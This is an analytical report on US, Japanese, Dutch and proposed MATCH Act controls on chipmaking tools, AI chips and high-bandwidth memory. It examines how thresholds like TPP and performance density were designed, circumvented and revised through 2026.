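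In January 2025 Japan proposed adding or tightening controls on testing and measuring equipment, chip design software and materials. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) describes the proposal as more specific and technical than the earlier rules, so Japan also seems to be moving toward longer descriptions. Timewell, a Japanese company that publishes compliance guides, reports that another proposal opened for comment on October 19, 2026.

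### Chinese deposition and etching tools

Neither country's list has any effect if a Chinese fab can buy a good enough tool at home, as has already happened once with etching. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled directional plasma etching tools under 3B001.c until 2015, when it removed them because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on such exports, could supply them. China is outside the arrangement, and the Chinese company AMEC was already selling tools of this kind. When BIS restored controls on etching tools in 2023, it said that only countries in the arrangement made the more precise equipment it was now listing.

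Reinsch (2024) argues in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that the controls push China to develop its own tools and buy more from other countries, which eventually weakens US companies. The controls do create this incentive, but China had wanted independence from foreign chip technology for decades before 2022, so the controls have probably sped up the replacement of foreign tools rather than started it.

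Three Chinese companies matter most for these two kinds of tools. Naura makes both, AMEC mainly makes etching tools, and Piotech makes deposition tools. The table gives their sales in the first half of 2025, from their half-year reports.

| Company | Etching (billion yuan) | Deposition (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Naura | More than 5 | More than 6.5 |
| AMEC | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Piotech | None | About 2, including some bonding tools |

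The total is roughly 17.5 billion yuan, or about $2.4 billion. Lam Research, a leading American supplier that specializes in etching and deposition, had about $3.3 billion in sales in China in the same six months, so the three Chinese companies together sold about three-quarters as much there as Lam did. The comparison is rough because Lam's figure includes parts and service, and Naura also sells to makers of solar cells and other simple devices. Sales figures also don't show whether a tool works on the hardest steps or only on easy ones.

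AMEC's growth suggests that replacement has gone furthest in etching. Its etching sales were about 9.8 billion yuan in 2025, up 35 percent from 2024. AMEC says that its tools already etch holes in production that are 60 times as deep as they are wide, and that a version for a ratio of 90 is close to market. A ratio of 60 is twice the limit in 3B993. It would also be just enough for YMTC's 232-layer chip, whose holes are about 120 times as deep as they are wide, if YMTC etches them in two equal decks. AMEC doesn't say how many wafers its tools spoil or how evenly they etch, and Lam and Tokyo Electron probably have an advantage in both.

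Chinese toolmakers' progress in deposition is more uneven. Piotech is strongest in plasma-enhanced CVD, which fabs need for insulating films on many kinds of chip. AMEC sells tungsten deposition tools, including an ALD tool for the kind of step that 3B001.d.7 covers, but its deposition business is still small. SiCarrier, which has links to Huawei, showed ALD, epitaxy and etching tools at a trade fair in Shanghai in March 2025. Tools shown at a fair may be years from reliable production, so the display is weak evidence that Chinese fabs can replace imported epitaxy tools for gate-all-around transistors.

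Evidence from buyers is more useful. YMTC relies on Chinese machines in its third fab, and it would hardly start a large fab that depended on them if they performed badly. That doesn't prove they are as good as American machines, which YMTC can't easily buy.

Chinese toolmakers still need good valves, power supplies and pumps, and the United States restricts sales of listed parts to them. American and allied toolmakers have some of their parts made in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security allows this for certain less sensitive items under a temporary license that runs until December 31, 2026, to give the companies time to find other suppliers. Until they do, their orders give Chinese parts makers experience that AMEC and Naura can benefit from.

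## Entries on AI chips and high-bandwidth memory

Entry 3A090 limits which finished AI chips China can buy, while the entries on tools limit its ability to produce chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, can read the limits in 3A090 and design a chip that falls just below them, as it has done several times since 2022.

### The test of October 2022

Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. Each chip does part of the calculation and exchanges results with the others, so training speed depends on how fast the chips calculate and how fast data moves between them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 entry covered a chip only if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips, not counting memory.

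The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. AI chips can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the two bit lengths usually give the same score. A chip scored 4,800 if it could do 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones.

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes per second. Its score was 4 percent above one limit and its link speed was exactly at the other, so BIS probably set the limits to cover this chip. About a month after BIS set them, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made the same change to its much faster H100. The resulting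 H800 scored 15,832, more than three times the limit, but the entry didn't cover it because its links were too slow.

Training slows by a smaller percentage than the links do. If a training step takes 100 milliseconds and the chips spend 20 of them waiting for data, cutting the link speed by a third lengthens the wait to 30 milliseconds and the whole step by 10 percent. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

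### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed the transfer rate from the test, although it told one commenter in the same document that it was keeping the rate. It also replaced the old score with "total processing performance" (TPP), a similar calculation with clearer rules. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. TPP counts this as two operations and uses the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. The old score used the bit length of the longest input or output. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the total in 32 bits, so a literal reading of the old rule could double their scores.

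BIS also added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area (in square millimeters) of the chip's logic dies with non-planar transistors. Without it, a buyer could have matched a restricted chip by combining several smaller ones.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 |
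| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 |

Under the 2023 rule, exporters could sell the chips in paragraph b to China if they notified BIS and it raised no objection within 25 days. The entry excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers, which exempts most gaming cards. Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,285, so the company made a version for China with 11 percent fewer active computing cores and a TPP of about 4,707.

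Soon after the rule came out, word spread that Nvidia had three more data center chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The table applies both tests to them, using Nvidia's published speeds. The figures for links exclude each chip's connection to the rest of the computer, but including it wouldn't change any result.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Covered by 2022 test | Covered by 2023 test |
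|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 826 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 814 | 2.9 | No | No |
| L20 | 1,912 | None | 609 | 3.1 | No | No |
| L2 | 1,544 | None | 294 | 5.3 | No | No |

Each of the three new chips is just below a different limit. The L2 is less than 4 percent below a TPP of 1,600, so its high density doesn't matter. The L20 is above 1,600 but 2 percent below the density limit of 3.2.

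The H20's TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400, the point at which the performance density limit drops from 3.2 to 1.6. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need at least 1,500 square millimeters of silicon (2,400 ÷ 1.6) to fall outside the entry. A lithography machine prints at most 858 square millimeters at a time, so the chip would need two nearly full-size dies. Nvidia instead used a die as large as the H100's and limited its computing power to 15 percent of the H100's. A company can lower a chip's performance density by wasting silicon, which is expensive but needs no new technology.

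### What TPP leaves out

TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip reads its memory. When an AI model writes text, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory for each new word or part of a word. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an A100, which reads 2,000 gigabytes per second, can do this at most about 29 times a second, while an H20, which reads 4,000, can do it about 57 times. The H20 has less than half the A100's TPP but can be twice as fast at this task. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can then use each weight it reads for several users.

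In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia, the requirement also applied to other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Entry 3A090 included neither measure, so the government was using a letter to fill a gap in the entry. Three months later the government assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The following month Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. This was a change of policy, since the H20 was no less capable than in April.

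### The H200 decision

The next decision went much further. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that companies could sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China if the US government received a 25 percent fee, as JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

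Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. It gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is within 1 percent of the new TPP limit, so BIS seems to have set the limit to fit a product it had already decided to allow. The H200 has 3.3 times the TPP at which 3A090 applies, and Nvidia still needs a license to sell it to China.

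BIS also tried to stop companies from designing new chips to fit the limits, as Nvidia had done for China with the A800 and the H20. The new policy applies only to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Half of Nvidia's newer B200 would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, so without this condition Nvidia could have designed such a chip for China. Applicants must also explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Total shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the company has sold for use in the United States.

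Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. That would be a good reason to raise the limits in 3A090, but BIS left them unchanged. It also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in most other countries. The relaxed license review therefore does not seem to reflect a technical finding that the 4,800 limit was out of date.

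The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But he told Congress on July 14, 2026, that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then China's government was also limiting purchases. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's US license was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

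Case-by-case review also depends on how well BIS knows the buyers. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), the New York Times reported in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm, to assemble H200 servers.

### Repairs and changes of policy

The table lists the main changes to the chip controls since 2022 with the most likely reason for each.

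| Date | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density replace the first test | The parameter failed (A800 and H800) |
| October 2023 | License requirement extends to more countries | Chinese companies were buying through third countries |
| December 2024 | HBM joins the entry | BIS had not restricted an important component |
| January 2025 | License requirement for the strongest chips becomes worldwide | Policy, along with concern about diversion |
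| January 2025 | Foundries must presume that advanced logic chips are AI chips | Foundries could not verify the parameters |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20, by letter | The parameter left out memory bandwidth |
| July 2025 | H20 sales can resume | Policy |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Policy |

Chips clearly escaped control because BIS measured the wrong thing in only two cases, the first test and the H20. The worldwide requirement lasted only a few months in practice, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule behind it and not enforce it. The entry's license table had initially applied the requirement by mistake to everything in 3A090 except the strongest chips, the ones BIS had meant to cover, and BIS had to correct the table in February.

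### The entry on high-bandwidth memory

Memory makers produce stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately, and a packaging company later joins them to a processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore restrict the memory even if China makes the processor itself. Entry 3A090.c, which BIS added in December 2024, covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. The density is the bandwidth divided by the area of the stack, or of the package if the stack is inside one.

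| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2, 2016 version | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 |
| GDDR7 graphics memory | 128 | 168 | 0.8 |

BIS said every HBM stack in production exceeded the limit, and even the early HBM2 stack in the table does. GDDR7, which is very fast for ordinary memory, reaches less than half the limit. BIS limited bandwidth density instead of total bandwidth because chip designers could otherwise have used more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. Unlike the DRAM definition, this entry covers sales of the memory itself.

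According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the main targets were Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C processors and SMIC, the company most able to manufacture them. A foreign direct product rule extends the entry to the Korean companies that make most of the world's HBM.

BIS made an exception for US and allied companies that have their chips packaged in China. It applies only to HBM with a density below 3.3, so it would cover the HBM2 stack in the table but not HBM3. If a Chinese company owns the packaging site, the exporter must check that it gets back as many stacks as it sent. A discrepancy of more than 1 percent counts as a warning sign, and an exporter that can't explain it must report it to BIS within 60 days. On an order of 10,000 stacks, 100 could go missing without exceeding that threshold, enough for about a dozen processors with eight stacks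 each.

A larger gap concerns HBM already packaged with a processor. If the package's main function is processing, 3A090.c doesn't apply, and whether 3A090 covers the package depends on the processor's TPP and performance density. This makes sense for genuine products, but someone could attach HBM to a weak processor, ship the package legally and remove the memory in China. In April 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis described a supply chain of this kind, with solder weak enough to make removal easy. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* argues that Chinese companies kept acquiring HBM through loopholes for a year after the rule and also bought tools to make their own.

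Changing the threshold of 2 wouldn't close this gap, because the stacks are well above it before anyone attaches them to a processor. BIS could instead restrict packages that have far more memory bandwidth than their processors could use.

### The node returns as a test for chips

Foundries make chips that other companies design, so they may not know who will end up with a chip controlled under 3A090. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei. The order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied any connection with Huawei. US officials later told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million dies that ended up with Huawei.

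The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) didn't name the case in its January 2025 rule for foundries, but it wrote that the risk of designers misstating a chip's performance "is not hypothetical". It added Sophgo to the Entity List the same week. Before the rule, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It had since found that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the limits in 3A090. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have a packaging company combine them. A foundry that wanted to check might be prohibited by its contract from analyzing the design file.

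BIS therefore went back to using the process node, which a foundry can verify immediately. If a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made at 16/14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume the chip is a data center AI chip under 3A090.a. This presumption covers phone processors and many other harmless chips, so BIS provided three ways to rebut it.

A designer that BIS has approved can state the chip's TPP and performance density. The first list had 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. Other designers could also state these figures, as "authorized" designers, if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no parent company in China, and gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

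Alternatively, the foundry can package the chip itself outside China and confirm that it has few enough transistors. An approved packaging company can also confirm this, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) initially listed 24 such companies. The table shows the limits in the version that BIS published in February 2025. The finished chip must have fewer transistors than the number given.

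| Date of shipment | Chip with HBM | Chip without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No higher limit given, so 30 billion |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The rising limits allow for ordinary chips gaining transistors over time. Apple's M4, a processor for laptops and tablets, already has 28 billion. But BIS gave no higher limit for 2028, probably by accident, so a 33-billion-transistor chip without HBM would pass in 2027, fail in 2028 and pass again in 2029. The paragraph that repeats the presumption also appears to contain a mistake, since it refers to chips below the transistor limits, while BIS's explanation of the rule refers to chips above them.

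The company can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the highest density its process allows. If the result exceeds the limit, it can make a closer estimate from the design file. An A100 has about 54 billion transistors, so one cut in half would have 27 billion, but it would still have a TPP of 2,496 and a performance density of 6.0, enough to fall under 3A090.a.2. On TSMC's 7-nanometer process, which allows about 91 million transistors per square millimeter, the first method gives about 38 billion for this chip, but the closer estimate would be near 27 billion. A dishonest customer could therefore get the chip past the presumption. Getting two of them past it in one package would be harder, because the transistors of all the dies in a package count together.

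Whether 16/14 nanometers is exactly the right line matters less here than in the definition of an advanced fab, because most ordinary chips can be excluded from the restricted group in another way. But the node alone can't identify an AI chip, and the rule relies heavily on BIS choosing trustworthy designers and packaging companies.

The rule became stricter for authorized designers after April 13, 2026. Since then they have had to apply for approval, and they lose their authorized status 180 days after applying. A company that applied on April 14 and hadn't received approval would have lost its authorized status on October 11. The presumption was still in force in late 2026, and Morrison Foerster's account of the November rule on remote access indicates that foundries now have fewer ways to rebut it.

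## The MATCH Act: listing the tools that China cannot make

BIS entries describe products, such as an immersion machine with an overlay of 2.4 nanometers or less. In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would restrict chipmaking tools based instead on whether China can make them. Allied countries would have to adopt the same restrictions or have the United States impose them. By December the bill had led to an open dispute with the Dutch government and the European Commission.

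### The gap between US and allied controls

A Japanese company can usually sell ordinary tools to advanced Chinese fabs, but a US company needs a license to supply those fabs. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on China reported that Chinese companies had bought about $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the five largest toolmakers, which are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. That was 66 percent more than in 2022 and 39 percent of the five companies' sales. The committee also found that differences among US, Dutch and Japanese rules had let foreign companies supply Chinese customers that American companies could not.

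These totals don't show that American companies lost much business overall. In fiscal 2024, China provided 37 percent of revenue at Applied Materials, 42 percent at Lam and 43 percent at KLA, compared with 36 percent at ASML and about 44 percent at Tokyo Electron. The American companies' shares would probably have been lower if foreign rivals had taken much of their Chinese sales. The difference in rules matters mainly at the advanced fabs that only foreign companies may supply, and national totals can't show how much those fabs bought. Fabs were also buying early because they expected more restrictions. China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen to about 20 percent, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

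Congress also acted because BIS had slowed down. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, says that BIS updated its chip controls every year from 2022 but made no substantive change after December 2024. BIS did widen its definition of DRAM in January 2025, but it seems to have left the entries on tools largely alone since then.

### Volume and quality

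The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) contains the most exact version of the new test. It covers a tool, or a component of one, if officials at the Commerce and State departments determine that no country of concern makes it in sufficient volume and with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but only China has a large chip industry, so in practice a tool is covered unless China meets both conditions.

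Sufficient volume means enough to meet 75 percent of current demand from all of these countries. If their fabs wanted 100 machines of one kind a year, China would have to make 75. For comparison, Shanghai Aishengna plans about 20 immersion machines for 2027. Demand is an awkward benchmark because fabs buy early when they expect a ban, and a rush of orders would raise the number of machines that Chinese companies had to make.

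To judge quality, officials have to imagine a company such as TSMC or Samsung choosing a tool for mass production and weighing its cost, speed, reliability and precision. The Chinese tool is good enough if the company would prefer it to the market leader's or have no preference. This test has the advantage of counting reliability, which a control list entry normally ignores, but it is very demanding. Advanced fabs don't buy Nikon's immersion machines, so a Chinese machine as good as Nikon's could fail the test even while Chinese fabs were using it to make 7-nanometer chips.

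US law already has a related concept, called foreign availability. Under part 768 of the EAR, BIS can lift a control if the restricted country can get a comparable product from a source outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. BIS gave this kind of reason when it stopped controlling some etching tools in 2015. Part 768 treats an equivalent Dutch or Japanese tool as a reason for the United States to lift its control, while the MATCH Act treats it as a reason to make the Netherlands or Japan restrict the tool as well.

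The original U.S. House version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) refers to production "in high volume" without giving a number, and doesn't define comparable capabilities. This would give officials more discretion but make their decisions harder for toolmakers to predict.

### A test fixed on the day of enactment

Both April bills require officials to review the list every year, but officials must judge China's production "as of the date of the enactment of this Act". Suppose one of them became law in December 2026, and officials listed an inspection tool because China couldn't make it. By 2031 Chinese companies might be making plenty of these tools, good enough for TSMC. Officials would still have to go by what China could make in 2026, so the tool would stay on the list. Foreign toolmakers would be shut out of a market that Chinese companies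 could supply, and Chinese fabs would lose very little.

The fixed date also affects new inventions. Nobody today produces a tool that will be invented in 2028, so the test, read literally, would cover that tool from the start, even if Chinese and foreign companies released it at the same time.

The Senate bill fixes the date at which production is measured but compares that volume with "current" demand. If officials took demand from the year of the review, a tool could leave the list because demand from Chinese fabs had fallen, but not because Chinese toolmakers had increased production.

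Fixing the date would make the rules predictable for companies and prevent China from getting a ban lifted by exaggerating its production. But lifting a ban once China catches up would also benefit the United States, since foreign toolmakers could return and compete for the customers that Chinese toolmakers had gained.

A later House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), deals with part of the problem. Representative Michael Baumgartner, the bill's House sponsor, offered it for a committee meeting on April 22. It drops the phrase about the date of enactment, so officials could consider what China makes at the time of each review, but it also sets a minimum list of tools that stay covered whatever China makes. Both House versions expire after five years, which limits how long an outdated ban could last. The Senate bill has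 no expiry date, so Congress would have to pass another law to end it.

### The tools named outright

Officials wouldn't need to apply the test to the most important tools. Both April bills name four kinds of equipment: immersion DUV machines, tools that etch or fill through-silicon vias, cryogenic etching tools, and tools that deposit cobalt. The original House bill covers them "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". A toolmaker therefore couldn't avoid the ban by selling a slightly less accurate immersion machine, such as one with an overlay of 2.5 nanometers, which is just outside BIS's present entry.

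Both bills also cover all equipment that already needs a license for every destination in China. They add the tools in entry 3B993, such as those that etch deep holes in memory chips, unless officials find that a particular tool doesn't belong on the list.

Banning a whole category of tools leaves no thresholds for toolmakers to design around, but it also covers tools that BIS deliberately left out. A ban on all cobalt deposition tools would reimpose controls that BIS lifted in 2023 on tools for 65-nanometer chips. A ban on all tools for through-silicon vias would cover the slower etching tools that BIS's entry misses, but it would also affect makers of camera sensors, who use such vias too. Neither bill defines "cryogenic", so a toolmaker could dispute how cold a tool has to be.

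The House substitute replaces the four names with export control entries as they stood on January 1, 2026. It includes all of 3B001 and 3B002, and one lithography paragraph of 3B993 without one of that paragraph's conditions. The omitted condition appears to be the one on overlay. If so, the ban would still cover every immersion machine.

The amendment would remove more than the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools that Tom's Hardware described. Tools for cobalt and through-silicon vias would also lose their automatic place on the list unless they met the parameters of an existing entry. The deep-hole etching tools in 3B993, which matter most for NAND, would be covered only if officials added them under the general test. AMEC already sells tools for etching deep holes, so officials would have to decide whether its products were good enough.

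| | House bill, April 2 | Senate bill, April 13 | House substitute, April 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume that China must reach | "High volume", undefined | 75 percent of demand | "High volume", undefined |
| Date for judging Chinese production | Enactment | Enactment | No fixed date |
| Tools named outright | Four kinds, including all immersion DUV | The same four kinds | Existing entries only |
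| Advanced-node definition | EAR text, no date given | EAR text, no date given | EAR text of January 1, 2026 |
| Servicing in covered fabs | License, with a policy of denial | License, with a policy of denial | License |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The rules on servicing could matter as much as the ban on sales, since Chinese fabs already own many of ASML's immersion machines. All three versions define servicing to include remote software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process. Under the April bills, the policy of denial also applies to servicing the listed tools elsewhere in China, except in existing foreign-owned fabs. ASML could therefore lose the right to repair an immersion machine in a fab that makes only 28-nanometer chips.

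The substitute requires a license for servicing but doesn't direct officials to deny one. A later paragraph makes this less clear because it requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and the paragraph just before it refers to a presumption of denial for exports.

### Which fabs the bill covers

Besides banning listed tools throughout China, the bill would stop almost any item, listed or not, from reaching certain fabs. It still identifies these fabs partly by BIS's definition of an advanced-node integrated circuit. For example, a Chinese fab that makes NAND with 128 layers would count even if it belonged to an obscure company.

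The April bills also single out SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and every Chinese toolmaker. The definition matters less for the largest companies because officials wouldn't have to establish what a particular SMIC building was making. The Senate bill extends the restriction to companies that have joint ventures or research agreements with any of these companies. Read literally, that could include a European chipmaker that works with Hua Hong.

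The definition matters more under the House substitute, which no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong. A Hua Hong fab would be covered only if it made advanced chips. Fab 6 in Shanghai would be a difficult case until officials could show that it had moved from research on 7-nanometer chips to production. The substitute also freezes the definition as it stood on January 1, 2026, so BIS could neither weaken the law by narrowing its own definition nor improve it, for instance by adding a test for three-dimensional DRAM.

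All three versions exempt existing fabs in China that are still owned by non-Chinese companies. Samsung's fab in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Dalian would therefore avoid the new ban, though they would still need their yearly US licenses. A new foreign-owned fab in China would not be exempt.

### 150 days for allies

The U.S. Senate version gives officials 60 days to draw up the first list and 90 days to brief Congress on their negotiations with allies. After 150 days, they must certify for each allied supplier country either that it has adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy has failed. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the country is taking concrete steps. If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the certification deadline would fall on May 30, 2027, and an extension could run until August 28.

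If a country missed the deadline, Commerce would have to extend US controls to its exports. The bill would let Commerce claim jurisdiction over a foreign machine that had any US content, or that contained a chip presumably made with US tools. Nearly every modern chipmaking machine meets that test, so the bill would in effect end BIS's exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. Commerce could also restrict the use of essential American components. ASML makes the light sources for its immersion machines in San Diego, which gives the United States considerable power over the company.

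Whether 150 days is enough depends mostly on whether a government wants to cooperate. Japan took about four months in 2023 to put its draft controls into effect, while the Netherlands took almost a year to match the US rule on the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Once an ally had equivalent controls, the United States could lift its own, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its controls.

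### The arguments for and against

The MATCH Act's sponsors want to stop China from buying chipmaking tools it can't make itself. The Office of Sen. Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) includes tools from allied countries as well as American ones. Rep. Michael Baumgartner is worried about what happens after China learns to make them, and his office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026) compares China's chip subsidies with those that helped it dominate solar panels. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, supports the bill because it would close gaps in the controls and strengthen coordination.

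A countrywide ban is also simpler to apply, because a seller has to know only that a machine is going to China, and a fab can't get around the ban by declaring that it makes ordinary chips. The sponsors' statements hardly mention this advantage. It is a good argument for banning immersion machines, since Chinese fabs have no comparable domestic machine yet. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further and said that without these tools China "can't make their own chips", but hundreds of machines are already in Chinese fabs.

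快科技 reports that ASML calls the bill a bad idea and expects a ban to speed up China's development of its own equipment. The company has an obvious financial interest, since up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026) reports JPMorgan's estimate that the proposed controls would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. That is half of China's present share of ASML's sales, so the bank apparently expects the company to keep much of its Chinese business.

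ASML's prediction is still plausible, since a fab that can't buy ASML's machines has more reason to help Aishengna improve its own. But China was already funding its own lithography program before anyone proposed this bill, so nobody knows by how many years a ban would speed that program up. If ASML is right, the fixed date in the April bills is a more serious flaw, because the ban would help create the conditions that make it ineffective.

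The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States making the decision. It already requires licenses for the immersion machines that BIS lists, so it accepts that some controls are necessary. In November it called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Members of the Dutch parliament made a different argument directly to Congress, warning that the United States could damage the technological lead it wants to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

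Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič took a similar position for the European Commission on November 30, when he said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The bill does begin with negotiations, and the Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement as the best and most sustainable path. But an ally negotiating under this bill would know that refusing to agree wouldn't prevent the restrictions.

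China's government also objects to the United States applying its laws abroad. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Communist Party's People's Daily Online, points out that the United States has no monopoly on chipmaking equipment and argues that it is using its own law to dictate other countries' policies. That is a fair description of what happens after the deadline, although the newspaper has its own reasons for wanting the allies to refuse. In April, China also issued regulations that allow countermeasures against unlawful foreign jurisdiction of this kind, so a toolmaker that obeyed the United States might face penalties in China.

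### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Congress had not passed the MATCH Act as of December 5, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, while the Senate bill went to the Banking Committee. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress normally passes every year.

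In mid-July, senators planned to include the MATCH Act in a package of changes to their version of the defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report posted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks. Democrats had just blocked debate on that version over the war in Iran and the bill's cost, not over chip controls. The House passed its own defense bill 216 to 212 on July 22, as Lee reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). In early October, the two chambers were still reconciling their versions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

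By early December, lawmakers were trying to get the MATCH Act into the final defense bill and hold the last votes before the year-end recess, 葉 reports. In that account, allies would get 150 days, as in the April bills, but negotiators could still choose the House substitute's 240 days or change the text again. A European official said the White House has told the EU that the bill is Congress's initiative. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten, who called the bill "extremely unwise", is now appealing to Congress directly, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports. If the MATCH Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

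## Which entries have stayed valid longer

People can call an entry valid because BIS hasn't had to revise its text, because its threshold still separates the products or fabs that BIS wanted to separate, or because China can't make the tool it covers. The MATCH Act would list most tools for the last reason.

The entries that have gone unchanged are not always the ones that still distinguish advanced chips from others. BIS has left the NAND threshold at 128 layers since 2022, but nearly every new NAND chip from a major manufacturer now exceeds it. BIS has rewritten the DRAM definition twice, and the third version distinguishes quite well between advanced and less advanced chips now on sale.

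An entry that has not been amended may still be out of date. In April 2025 the government decided that Nvidia's H20 was too capable for China, but it sent the company a letter instead of amending 3A090. Counting amendments would miss this failure of the entry's definition.

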